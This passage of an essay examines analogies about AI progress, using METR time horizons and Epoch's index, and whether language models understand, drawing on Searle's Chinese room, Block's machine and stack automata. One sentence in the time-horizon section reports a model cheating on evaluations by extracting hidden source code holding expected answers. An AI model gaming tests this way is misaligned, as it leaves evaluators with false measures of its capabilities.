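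Even the narrower claim averages over different skills. Lee's breakdown gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trails it in software engineering, where Fable scores 167. Ho and colleagues similarly found that several older Anthropic models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, and the problem is much larger when the scale has to include chimpanzees and humans.

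### The same claim in hours

A second measure, the 50% time horizon, has a real zero. The research organisation METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself often finishes much sooner.

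The January table in METR (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Because minutes form a ratio scale, the claim that GPT-6 is to GPT-5 what GPT-5 was to GPT-4 can sensibly refer to equal differences or equal multiples. Equal differences predict 2 × 214 − 3.5 = 424.5 minutes for GPT-6, or about 7 hours. Equal multiples predict 214² / 3.5, or about 13,100 minutes (218 hours), which is about thirty times as long. Equal multiples are the more natural reading, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that exponential growth fits the record much better than a straight line, but a speaker who gives only the comparison could mean either.

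Calculating the third proportional involves squaring the middle term, which magnifies any error in it. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20 per cent, from 214 minutes to 171, the prediction would fall from 218 hours to about 140. METR's page also still gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, based on an older and smaller set of tasks. If GPT-5's value comes from one set and GPT-4's from the other, the measure changes between the pairs.

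Neither 140 nor 218 hours could be confirmed with that set of tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated. METR (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing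 capabilities as getting harder to measure.

One can try to get around this with the index. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. Astra's 17 points would then be 3.4 doublings, which turns GPT-5's 214 minutes into about 38 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made from Anthropic's internal index. Both estimates are far below 218 hours, so the claim seems to fail here as well. The conversion is rough, though. It gives a 29-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while METR's figures show a 61-fold rise.

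Naam's main objection is that such horizons greatly overstate what the models can do in real work. He calculates that on research tasks inside the companies, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the index are 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's reported results also support his objection. Its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March, though staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

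These figures are a good reason not to read "38 hours" as a week of an employee's job, but they can't settle the claim about GPT-6. OpenAI's series begins in January 2026, so it has no value for GPT-4 or for GPT-5 at its release. Without those values, we can't measure the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and compare it with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

### From preschooler to high-schooler

The best-known extrapolation of this kind is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027. He thought it strikingly plausible that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

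Aschenbrenner supported his school-age comparison with estimates of "effective computation", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently training uses it. He estimated that GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) above GPT-2. Extending the trends in both computation and efficiency, he expected another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. He also expected gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. The school-age comparison therefore rested on a falsifiable claim that the 2027 model would exceed GPT-4 in effective computation by about as large a multiple as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

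Later data support this part of the argument fairly well. Ho and colleagues find that capability on their scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about 0.39 units on average, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units. On those figures, five orders of magnitude more training computation than GPT-4 would add about 45 points on Epoch's index, giving a score of about 170. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 more than a year before the end of 2027. This estimate is rough because the average comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models whose results differ a good deal. Using the lowest or highest of the three gives a score of 158 or 179.

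The objection is that school ages are not a measured scale of capability. If the preschooler is 4 and the high-schooler 17, adding the same difference again gives a person of 30, and multiplying by the same ratio gives one of 72. Nobody means either of these, so it is unclear what would make the step from a high-schooler to an AI researcher the same size as the step from a preschooler to a high-schooler. The ages do give an order, but an order only requires the next model to be better than a high-schooler, even if only slightly.

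The middle term is also used in two senses. GPT-4 was compared to a high-schooler largely because of its performance in school subjects and exams. A real high-schooler can also remember last week, learn a summer job by watching, and notice when a task has gone wrong, and these abilities are a large part of how a student eventually becomes a researcher. A model that matches the student on exams may lack them, so we can't use the student's path to predict what the next model will be able to do. This would be true even if the growth in computation were perfectly regular and there were no capability thresholds along the way.

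Aschenbrenner's forecast period has another year left. In November 2026 OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people, although one researcher working on the early stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones.

Replacing the school ages with models doesn't entirely solve the problem. Ho and colleagues suggest "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a unit, since many researchers have used both models and have a sense of the difference. They then ask what tasks to expect from a system two such jumps beyond the best available, and concede that people's intuitions are vague.

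## Checking that the relation supports the conclusion

A relation can hold at both steps and still give no reason to believe the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme example that Peter Achinstein gave in 1964, which compares "has the same colour as" among swans with "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Under both relations, each thing matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

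The similarities are real but unrelated to why swans gather. A good argument needs a connection between what the two cases share and the feature being inferred, and philosophers disagree about what kind of connection is sufficient.

### Why counting similarities fails

According to a common guideline, an analogy gets stronger as the similarities increase. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things we know fairly well agree in 9 of their 10 known properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. Applied to Achinstein's three properties alone, this rule would make it certain that line segments gather in groups. Adding differences to the list, such as feathers, would lower the probability, but never to zero.

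The count also depends on what we treat as a property. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, discuss the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that if any set of objects counts as a property, every pair of objects has equally many properties in common. Suppose the world contained only a language model, a script and a teapot. The model and the script would share two properties, the set of just those two objects and the set of all three. The model and the teapot would also share two. To get the sensible answer that the model is more like the script, we have to decide which properties matter, and the two sides of an argument will usually decide differently.

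Even when everyone agrees on the similarities, they can support one conclusion and not another. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives the example of someone who has examined a single red robin, whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak has a scratch. We would expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak but not to have the scratch, although both predictions rest on the same similarity between the birds. This is because inheritance largely fixes a robin's proportions, whereas an accident probably caused the scratch.

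### Hesse's conditions

Hesse's 1966 book set three conditions for a scientific analogy. The source and the target must have observable similarities. In the source, these similarities must be causally connected with the feature projected onto the target. The target must not have been shown to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source.

The causal condition rules out the swans, since the logical form of "has the same colour as" doesn't cause flocking. The history of heat illustrates the condition on essential differences. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, and physicists long treated it as a fluid. But the theory of fluids relies on the total quantity staying the same during the flow. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so the total amount of heat can change. In Hesse's view, this made the analogy unacceptable.

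Each of the three conditions also excludes some good arguments. Mathematicians reason by analogy without observing anything or appealing to causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking these properties to attraction by metal points, only that they went together in the laboratory, but he was right to add "Let the experiment be made." A rectangle and a box differ essentially, in their number of dimensions, yet some arguments from one to the other are sound.

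A causal connection in the source does not guarantee a true conclusion. Norton gives several examples in *Analogy* (2011). Fish can survive underwater because they have gills, but whales live underwater without them. Sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists expected light to travel through one too, which they called the ether. Physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity. These analogies looked strong until people learned more about the target.

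### Structure-mapping and systematicity

Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy focuses on relations and how they fit together. In the comparison between an atom and the solar system, the nucleus attracts the electrons as the sun attracts the planets. The match is better if the attraction also causes the orbiting in both cases, because "causes" connects the two relations. Under the principle of systematicity, which Gentner proposed in 1983, a feature in such a connected system is more likely to carry over to the target than an isolated one.

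The principle fits how people reason, since Gentner cites experiments in which they preferred connected systems of relations to separate ones. That preference doesn't show that a more systematic match makes the conclusion more likely.

Mars is a counterexample to the principle of systematicity. McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple organisms might also exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so ancient Mars is a better candidate for life than Mars today. But the principle implies that the analogy supports life on Mars today more strongly, because today's Mars is freezing, like Antarctica. The cold is an additional match, but it makes life less likely.

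Gentner adds that an inference must not contradict what we already know about the target and, if we have a goal, should be relevant to it. These requirements don't rule out the mistake, because the claim that there is life on Mars today contradicts nothing established and is relevant to anyone searching for it. The principle can also undervalue surface resemblances. The archaeologists who interpreted the Moche pots relied on marks that looked like those of living potters.

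### A prior association and no critical difference

The philosopher Paul Bartha first requires a connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the projected feature. He calls this a prior association. It may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so the requirement covers analogies in mathematics as well as Franklin's analogy about lightning. His second requirement is that nothing we know rules out the same kind of connection in the target. A difference that rules it out is a critical difference.

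Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. For example, with a perimeter of 20, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, a 4 by 6 rectangle has 24, and a 1 by 9 rectangle has 9. The general proof is that if the sides are x and c − x, where c is half the perimeter, calculus shows that the area x(c − x) is largest when x is c/2. One might guess that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length.

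To judge the guess, we look at what the proof depends on: the area is the product of the sides, the sum of the sides is fixed, and there is a rule for finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have counterparts for all three, so the additional dimension is not a critical difference. The guess is correct. For example, if a box's edges add up to 60, its three dimensions add up to 15. A 5 by 5 by 5 cube then has a volume of 125, whereas a 4 by 5 by 6 box has a volume of 120.

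An analogy passes Bartha's test if the target is known to have at least one of the features the connection depends on and isn't known to lack any of them. Unchecked features don't count against the analogy. The standard is low because passing only makes the conclusion worth investigating.

Walliser and colleagues object that terms such as "critical" are ambiguous and that Bartha's criteria don't show how to combine several considerations into a precise conclusion. They are right, but the test still gives two people who disagree something specific to investigate, which they would not get from counting similarities.

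### Determination rules

Davies and Russell asked what we would have to know for an argument by analogy to be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same design, we can't infer much about the colour of Bob's car from the colour of John's. But if John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too, because we know roughly what determines a car's value and that the two cars match in those respects.

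A determination rule states this kind of knowledge. P determines Q if the following holds for all x and y:

if P(x) = P(y), then Q(x) = Q(y)

Here P(x) can be a list of features. Suppose that P is a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and that Q is its value. The argument then runs:

1. P determines Q.
2. P(John's car) = P(Bob's car) = Ford, Mustang, GLX, V6, good, 1982.
3. Q(John's car) = $3,500.
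4. Therefore, Q(Bob's car) = $3,500.

The rule doesn't tell us what any car is worth, so we still need the price of John's. If we instead knew that all cars of this description were worth $3,500, we could price Bob's car without mentioning John's, and we wouldn't need the analogy. When Q is a feature that a thing either has or lacks, the rule means that either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does, and the source shows which.

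In a three-term comparison, x and y are pairs. Under the rule, if the step from Z to Y and the step from Y to X agree in P, they also agree in Q. This premise is weaker than the one supplied earlier for Version A, that a certain kind of step never adds understanding. The determination rule requires only that either all steps of that kind add understanding or none do. The argument must then use the step from commands to scripts to establish which is true.

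The argument is now valid, but someone still has to establish the determination rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Researchers who test drugs on animals, for instance, don't know every factor that affects how a drug works, so they have no such rule. They test partly to find effects that theory didn't predict.

People sometimes know what determines something before they know the details. Davies and Russell point out that a postcode determines which American state an address is in, and we can know this without knowing which code belongs to which state. They also say that nationality determines native language with a few exceptions, though Belgium and India are large ones. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, for cases where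 P doesn't fully determine Q.

A speaker can also be less than certain of the rule. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of it, and certain that the two cars match and that John's is worth $3,500, should be at least 70 per cent sure that Bob's is worth the same. A critic could refute the rule by finding two matching cars with different values.

### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. In his view, an analogy is always justified by a particular fact about the cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. If someone doubts the inference, the remedy is to investigate that fact.

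His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo reported seeing bright points in the dark part of the moon, beyond the advancing edge of the sunlight. They grew and then joined the lit area, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains below. Some first appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge. Galileo took the diameter to be about 2,000 miles, so these peaks were more than 100 miles into the dark. By Pythagoras's theorem, a peak lit by a straight ray 100 miles past the edge is √(1,000² + 100²) miles from the moon's centre, or about 1,005, so it stands more than 4 miles above the surface.

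This conclusion depends on the dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Earth's mountains are a convenient illustration, but Norton says Galileo could equally have used a head turning towards a lantern, whose light reaches the tip of the nose first.

Engineers treat some analogies in the same way. When gas flows through a tube, it loses momentum through friction and heat to the walls. According to the Reynolds analogy, these two losses are proportional, so engineers can estimate the heat loss from the friction, which is much easier to measure. They tested the analogy by measuring both, and found that it is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

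Bartha agrees that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, but he replies that people often find the general fact only after they draw the analogy. They can see that the guess about cubes is promising before anyone has stated a theorem covering both rectangles and boxes. Once they have the theorem, they no longer need the analogy. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks likewise had no independent evidence that both followed the same laws, because they were still trying to find that out.

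Norton (2020), in *Author's Responses*, agrees with most of this. He says that he is explaining what makes an inference good, not how scientists arrive at one, and that the fact of analogy can justify an inference even if nobody has identified it. Without such a fact, he says, the inference is a fallacy. He applies this standard to the tuning forks too, but nobody could have done so at the time, because it depends on facts that physicists discovered decades later.

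Bartha's test is more useful than Norton's when an analogy is meant to suggest something to investigate, as the tuning-fork analogy was, because people can apply it with what they already know. If someone wants us to believe the conclusion, we can fairly ask for Norton's local fact and the evidence for it.

### The same step with different effects

Simple imaginary machines let us check exactly what one more step adds. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols from left to right and then accepts or rejects it. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and it has no other memory. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

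Suppose a finite-state machine has to accept strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, such as "(()())", and reject strings such as "(()". A machine with three states can't do this for every string. It could have read zero, one, two or three opening brackets, and because it has only three states, at least two of these four cases must leave it in the same state. If those are one bracket and three, adding a closing bracket gives "()", which the machine should accept, and "((()", which it should reject, but it will treat them alike. The same argument applies to a machine with a million states, though the strings may need to be longer.

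A stack is a pile of symbols with no limit on its height. The machine can put a symbol on top or take the top one off. To check brackets, it adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. It rejects the string if it ever has to remove a symbol from an empty pile, or if the pile isn't empty at the end. If there are round and square brackets, it also checks that each closing bracket matches the symbol it removes, so it rejects "([)]". One stack is enough for brackets nested to any depth.

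A machine with one stack cannot check that a string has equal runs of a, b and c, as in "aaabbbccc". It can add a symbol for each a and remove one for each b, but then the stack is empty when the c's begin, and the machine has no record of how many there should be. Computer scientists have proved that no other method works with one stack. With a second stack, the machine can also add a symbol there for each b and remove one for each c.

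Two stacks can do much more than this. A Turing machine, the standard model of what computers can compute in principle, moves back and forth along an endless tape, reading and rewriting symbols. Two stacks can replace the tape, with one holding everything to the left of the current position and the other holding the rest. To move right, the machine transfers the top symbol from the right stack to the left one.

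A third stack might make some calculations faster, but it doesn't make new ones possible. A Turing machine can keep the contents of three stacks on one tape, with markers between them, so a machine with two stacks can do everything a machine with three can.

| Stacks | Brackets nested to any depth | Equal runs of a, b and c | Anything a Turing machine can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
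| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |

"Three stacks are to two what two are to one" is true if the shared relation is "has one more stack than". But adding the second stack made new problems solvable and adding the third did not, so the comparison would mislead anyone who used it to predict what a third stack would do. That prediction assumes that the number of stacks added determines whether new problems become solvable, which is false because both steps add one stack but have different results.

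We could repair the premise by including in P the number of stacks the machine already has. The resulting determination rule is true, but it no longer helps the comparison, because the two steps start from different numbers of stacks. They therefore differ in P, and we can't use the rule to infer anything about one from the other. Three-term comparisons often have this problem, because the second step always starts where the first one ended.

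### Chain arguments and the heap

A longer argument of the same kind goes, "No single step adds understanding, so none is ever added." Written out, its premises are that the first stage has no understanding and that if one stage has none, the next has none either. It follows that no stage has any, however long the series is. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises, usually the second.

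The stacks show how checking only some of the steps can make someone too confident in the second premise. Someone who checked every step from two stacks up to a million would find that none made a new problem solvable. From those 999,998 cases they might conclude that adding a stack never does, but they would be wrong about the first two steps, from zero stacks to one and from one to two.

The other is to judge a step by what the added part can do alone. A stack only stores symbols, so it can't check whether brackets match. A finite automaton can't do this either if the brackets can be nested to any depth. A finite automaton with a stack can, so a combination may be able to do what neither part can do alone.

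The paradox of the heap, usually attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, has the same form. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap, even when piled up. Nobody can name the grain that makes a heap, though in the stacks example we can name the step at which the machine becomes able to check brackets.

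Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some believe there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, though we can't know what it is. Others believe that being a heap is a matter of degree, so each grain makes the pile slightly more of a heap. On both views, the premise about adding one grain is not completely true. We can also be sure that a pile of a million grains is a heap without knowing where heaps begin. So our inability to say which step added something is poor evidence that nothing was added.

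The argument also works in reverse. If taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Similarly, an enthusiast could start with a person who understands, claim that no tiny simplification removes understanding, and conclude that a thermostat understands. This argument has the same form as the sceptic's and is no better. Rejecting both arguments leaves the original question open, because a long series of steps may still add nothing that matters.

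### Gradual, threshold and saturating properties

How well one step in a series predicts the next depends on how the projected feature changes. Some features change by about the same amount at each step. The weight of a pile of sand, for example, increases slightly with each grain. For such features, two steps are a reasonable guide to a third.

Other properties have a threshold. Nobody can cross a bridge built out from one bank until the last section is in place. If the bridge has ten sections, someone who saw that nobody could cross after each of the first nine was added would be wrong to expect the same after the tenth.

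A saturating property increases at first and then stops, as when sugar is added to a cup of tea until no more will dissolve. What a machine can compute in principle saturates at two stacks, so a third adds nothing. Someone who had seen only the first two steps, from no stacks to one and from one to two, might have thought the property was gradual. The enthusiast's version of the chain argument, "every step so far has added ability, so the next one will too", fails here.

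The same change can look gradual or sudden depending on how we describe the feature. If a finite automaton has to check only one kind of bracket, each additional state lets it handle one more level of nesting, so the improvement is gradual. With two kinds, it also has to track the order in which the brackets opened, and handling 30 levels takes more than two billion states. The feature "can handle 30 levels" therefore appears only once the automaton has that many states. Adding a stack immediately allows unlimited depth, which no finite number of states can provide.

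We therefore can't tell from two steps alone which kind of property we have. We also need to know something about why each step had its effect, or to have results from more steps in the series.

### A checklist

These questions combine the checks so far and apply to sceptical and enthusiastic comparisons alike:

1. What is the conclusion, and does anything support it if we delete the comparison?
2. Does one specific relation hold at both steps, with the middle term meaning the same thing each time?
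3. If the argument depends on the size of the steps, what measures them?
4. In the source, what connects the shared relation to the projected feature, and what is the evidence for that connection?
5. Which features does the connection depend on, and is any of them missing from the target?
6. Is there a case where the same step had a different effect, perhaps because it started from a different place?
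7. Is the projected feature gradual, or does it have a threshold or a point where it stops increasing?
8. Could we find out about the target directly instead?

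## Whether a language model is only a larger bash script

The premise of Version A is that a language model is to a script what a script is to a command, and its conclusion is that models understand nothing. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that a tool never gains understanding by doing in one step what a person would otherwise do with several simpler tools.

We can show that this premise is false without knowing anything about language models. Suppose a photographer normally runs one script to shrink her pictures, another to rename them and a third to upload them. Instead, she asks an assistant to get the pictures ready for a client. He does the work of all three scripts in response to one request, so he stands to the scripts as a script stands to commands, but unlike the scripts, he understands the request.

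The sceptic can fairly reply that the comparison was about programs, not people, but this changes the argument. The only reason the assistant is no longer an exception is that he isn't a program, so the conclusion now depends on whether a program can understand, and the answer to that varies with what we mean by "understand".

### The features of scripts and models

On an ability account, understanding something means being able to use it well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes functional understanding as roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks.

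On a process account, it also matters how a system produces its behaviour. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones simply copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so his play tells us nothing about his own intelligence. (Block writes about intelligence, but the same thought applies to understanding.)

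On a causal-powers account, brains produce understanding much as plants produce sugar. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, holds that only a thing with the same causal powers as a brain can understand.

The table marks how each feature bears on understanding under these accounts:

| Feature | Typical bash script | Language model | Ability | Process | Causal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
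| Runs as machine instructions | yes | yes | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |
| Turns inputs into outputs | yes | yes | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Source of its rules | explicit lines of code | weights fitted to data | irrelevant | unknown | irrelevant |
| Copes with cases nobody planned for | rarely | often | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| How it reaches an answer | follows the written steps | hard to tell from outside | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant |

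The second row is irrelevant everywhere because people and thermostats also turn inputs into outputs. The third row contains an "unknown" because the process account is incomplete. Nobody wrote the model's answers in advance, which removes one reason for calling them someone else's work, but training might still have stored other people's answers in the weights. Anyone who means a conscious grasp of the request should probably write "unknown" in almost every row, because scientists disagree about what consciousness requires.

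The similarities between scripts and models matter only on the causal-powers account. On the ability account, the difference in the fourth row is critical. A script has no more understanding on this account than its individual commands, because its lines cover only the cases its writer foresaw. If somebody has renamed the photograph folder, a model with tools can list the folders, find the new name and change its command. It may not do this reliably, but we can't assume that it fails for the same reason as the script.

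### Two senses of "bash script"

"Bash script" can mean the kind of script people usually write, such as the ten lines that shrink photographs, or any script that someone could write, which covers far more. Bash can keep two lists, add and remove items at the end of each, and choose its next step with conditions and loops, so it can imitate the two-stack machine described earlier. Given unlimited memory and time, a bash script could therefore carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

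A Bash script could run a language model, because running one is mostly multiplication and addition. Bash has only whole-number arithmetic, but a script can treat 0.37 as 37 hundredths. A model with ten billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations for each token. If Bash managed a million operations a second, which would be fast for Bash, each token would take about five and a half hours, and a ten-token reply would take more than two days. Apart from rounding, the reply would be the same as the usual software's.

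The claim "Bash scripts understand nothing" is very plausible for typical scripts, but a script that runs a language model isn't typical. The claim covers that script if it is about everything one could write in Bash, but then we can't tell whether it is true without first knowing whether language models understand. Someone who shifts between the two meanings can seem to have a claim that is both obviously true and relevant to models.

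Being written in Bash can't be the property that rules out understanding. The same computer could run the Bash version of a language model and the usual version, so even an account based on physical causes gives little reason to treat them differently. The algorithm is a better candidate. For example, one program might look up 7 times 8 in a stored table while another adds 7 eight times. A programmer could write either in Bash, and they would still differ under the process account.

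### Searle's Chinese room

Searle made the best-known argument that no algorithm is enough for understanding. He was responding to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer that he did not, although the story doesn't include that fact. Some researchers thought such programs literally understood the stories.

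Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese texts and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done what a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

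Searle concludes that "Instantiating a computer program is never by itself a sufficient condition of intentionality." Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. His argument does not depend on how simple Schank's programs were, and he applies it to any Turing machine simulation of the mind. He accepts that understanding can come in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he says that the programmed computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands "exactly nothing".

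Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines that think, and that an artefact with the same causal powers could think too. But he objects to the idea that the right program would be enough. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding.

The usual objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. The finite automaton with a stack was an example of this pattern, since the two together can match brackets that neither could match alone. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

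In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy responds using Jekyll and Hyde. If Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll, Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, provided certain other conditions for understanding are met. Searle thinks replies like this assume what they need to prove, but he also assumes that any understanding produced by the man's work would have to belong to the man.

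The size of the task is another reason for caution. At one operation a second, a man working through the ten-token exchange with the ten-billion-parameter model would need more than 6,000 years. Our intuition about what such a process could understand comes from picturing someone following a rule book for an afternoon. That doesn't refute Searle, but it makes the intuition less reliable, and his argument depends heavily on it.

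Searle also criticises a comparison that enthusiasts liked, "mind is to brain as program is to hardware". He gives three differences. The same program can run on water pipes, which in his view have no mind. A belief is defined by its content, whereas a program is purely formal. Mental states are products of the brain, but a program isn't a product of the computer in that way. Identifying specific differences is the right way to object to an analogy, although his opponents could reply that whether the water pipes have a mind is part of the dispute.

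### Block's machine

Block's argument is narrower than Searle's, and he uses a machine that a programmer could fairly describe as a large script. Suppose a team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker's replies all make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. The machine can hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any cleverness in its replies belongs to the people who thought of them.

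Block's machine could not be built in practice. He cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the team would have to consider 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible answers.

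That is a good reply for his purpose, but version A depends on a claim about real models. A model with 10^10 parameters can't store a list anywhere near that long, so it must produce its answers some other way. This doesn't prove that it understands them. Block points out that a smaller store combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people misread questions and get bored.

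Memorisation is a serious possibility for language models too. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report a finding that neural networks can learn the labels of millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no general rule to discover. They nevertheless conclude that language models also blend patterns from their training to produce new text.

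Some of the evidence comes from SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", each paired with a sequence of actions. Researchers train a network on some commands and test it on combinations and lengths that weren't in the training data. Early networks did much worse on the new commands than on the old ones. Later networks reached good to perfect accuracy on the new commands, with changes to the network or extra training data. A list of stored answers couldn't do this, because the tested answers weren't on the list. But SCAN is a small artificial language, and a commercial chatbot may have learned something different from what these networks learned.

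Block doesn't extend his conclusion to every designed machine. He expects that if anyone builds an intelligent machine, it will have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says that its intelligence will then be its own. He thinks his own machine lacks "richness" of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what that is. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the process account altogether and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour. If he is right, the ability account may be enough.

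### Shanahan on mental words

A sceptic can also recommend caution without claiming that understanding is impossible. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make it easier to see language models as more human than they are. He advises us to keep reminding ourselves how the models work.

Many readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is just a token predictor and so can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he did not mean this and wishes he had written more carefully. He prefers to ask how we use words, or should use them, and says that by "really" and "just" he was making no claim about the ultimate nature of the systems. He also notes that people use "large language model" both for the model and for the system around it, which makes such misreadings easier.

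This supports checking how a system works before we describe it in mental terms. It doesn't support version A's flat conclusion.

### Whether the comparison adds anything

Searle's argument would give the sceptic that conclusion, because it has a premise about all programs:

1. No program understands anything merely by running.
2. A computer running a language model has nothing else that could produce understanding.
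3. So it understands nothing.

Neither premise of version A mentions bash scripts, so if both are true, the conclusion follows without the comparison. If the sceptic doesn't accept a premise about all programs, the comparison can't establish it, because short scripts are a small and unusual sample of programs. Their authors spelled out what to do in the cases they foresaw, which could explain why the scripts lack understanding. Inferring from them that no program understands is like checking the steps from two stacks to a million and concluding that adding a stack never makes a difference.

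The sceptic may answer that the comparison is meant only to shift the burden of proof. On this view, every program we know well, from the adding machine to the photograph script, works without understanding, so we should assume the same of a new program until someone shows otherwise.

Psychologists who study animals have long followed Morgan's Canon, under which they don't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one explains what it does. Millière and Buckner similarly suggest treating the idea that a language model is like Block's machine as a null hypothesis, a starting assumption that evidence can overturn.

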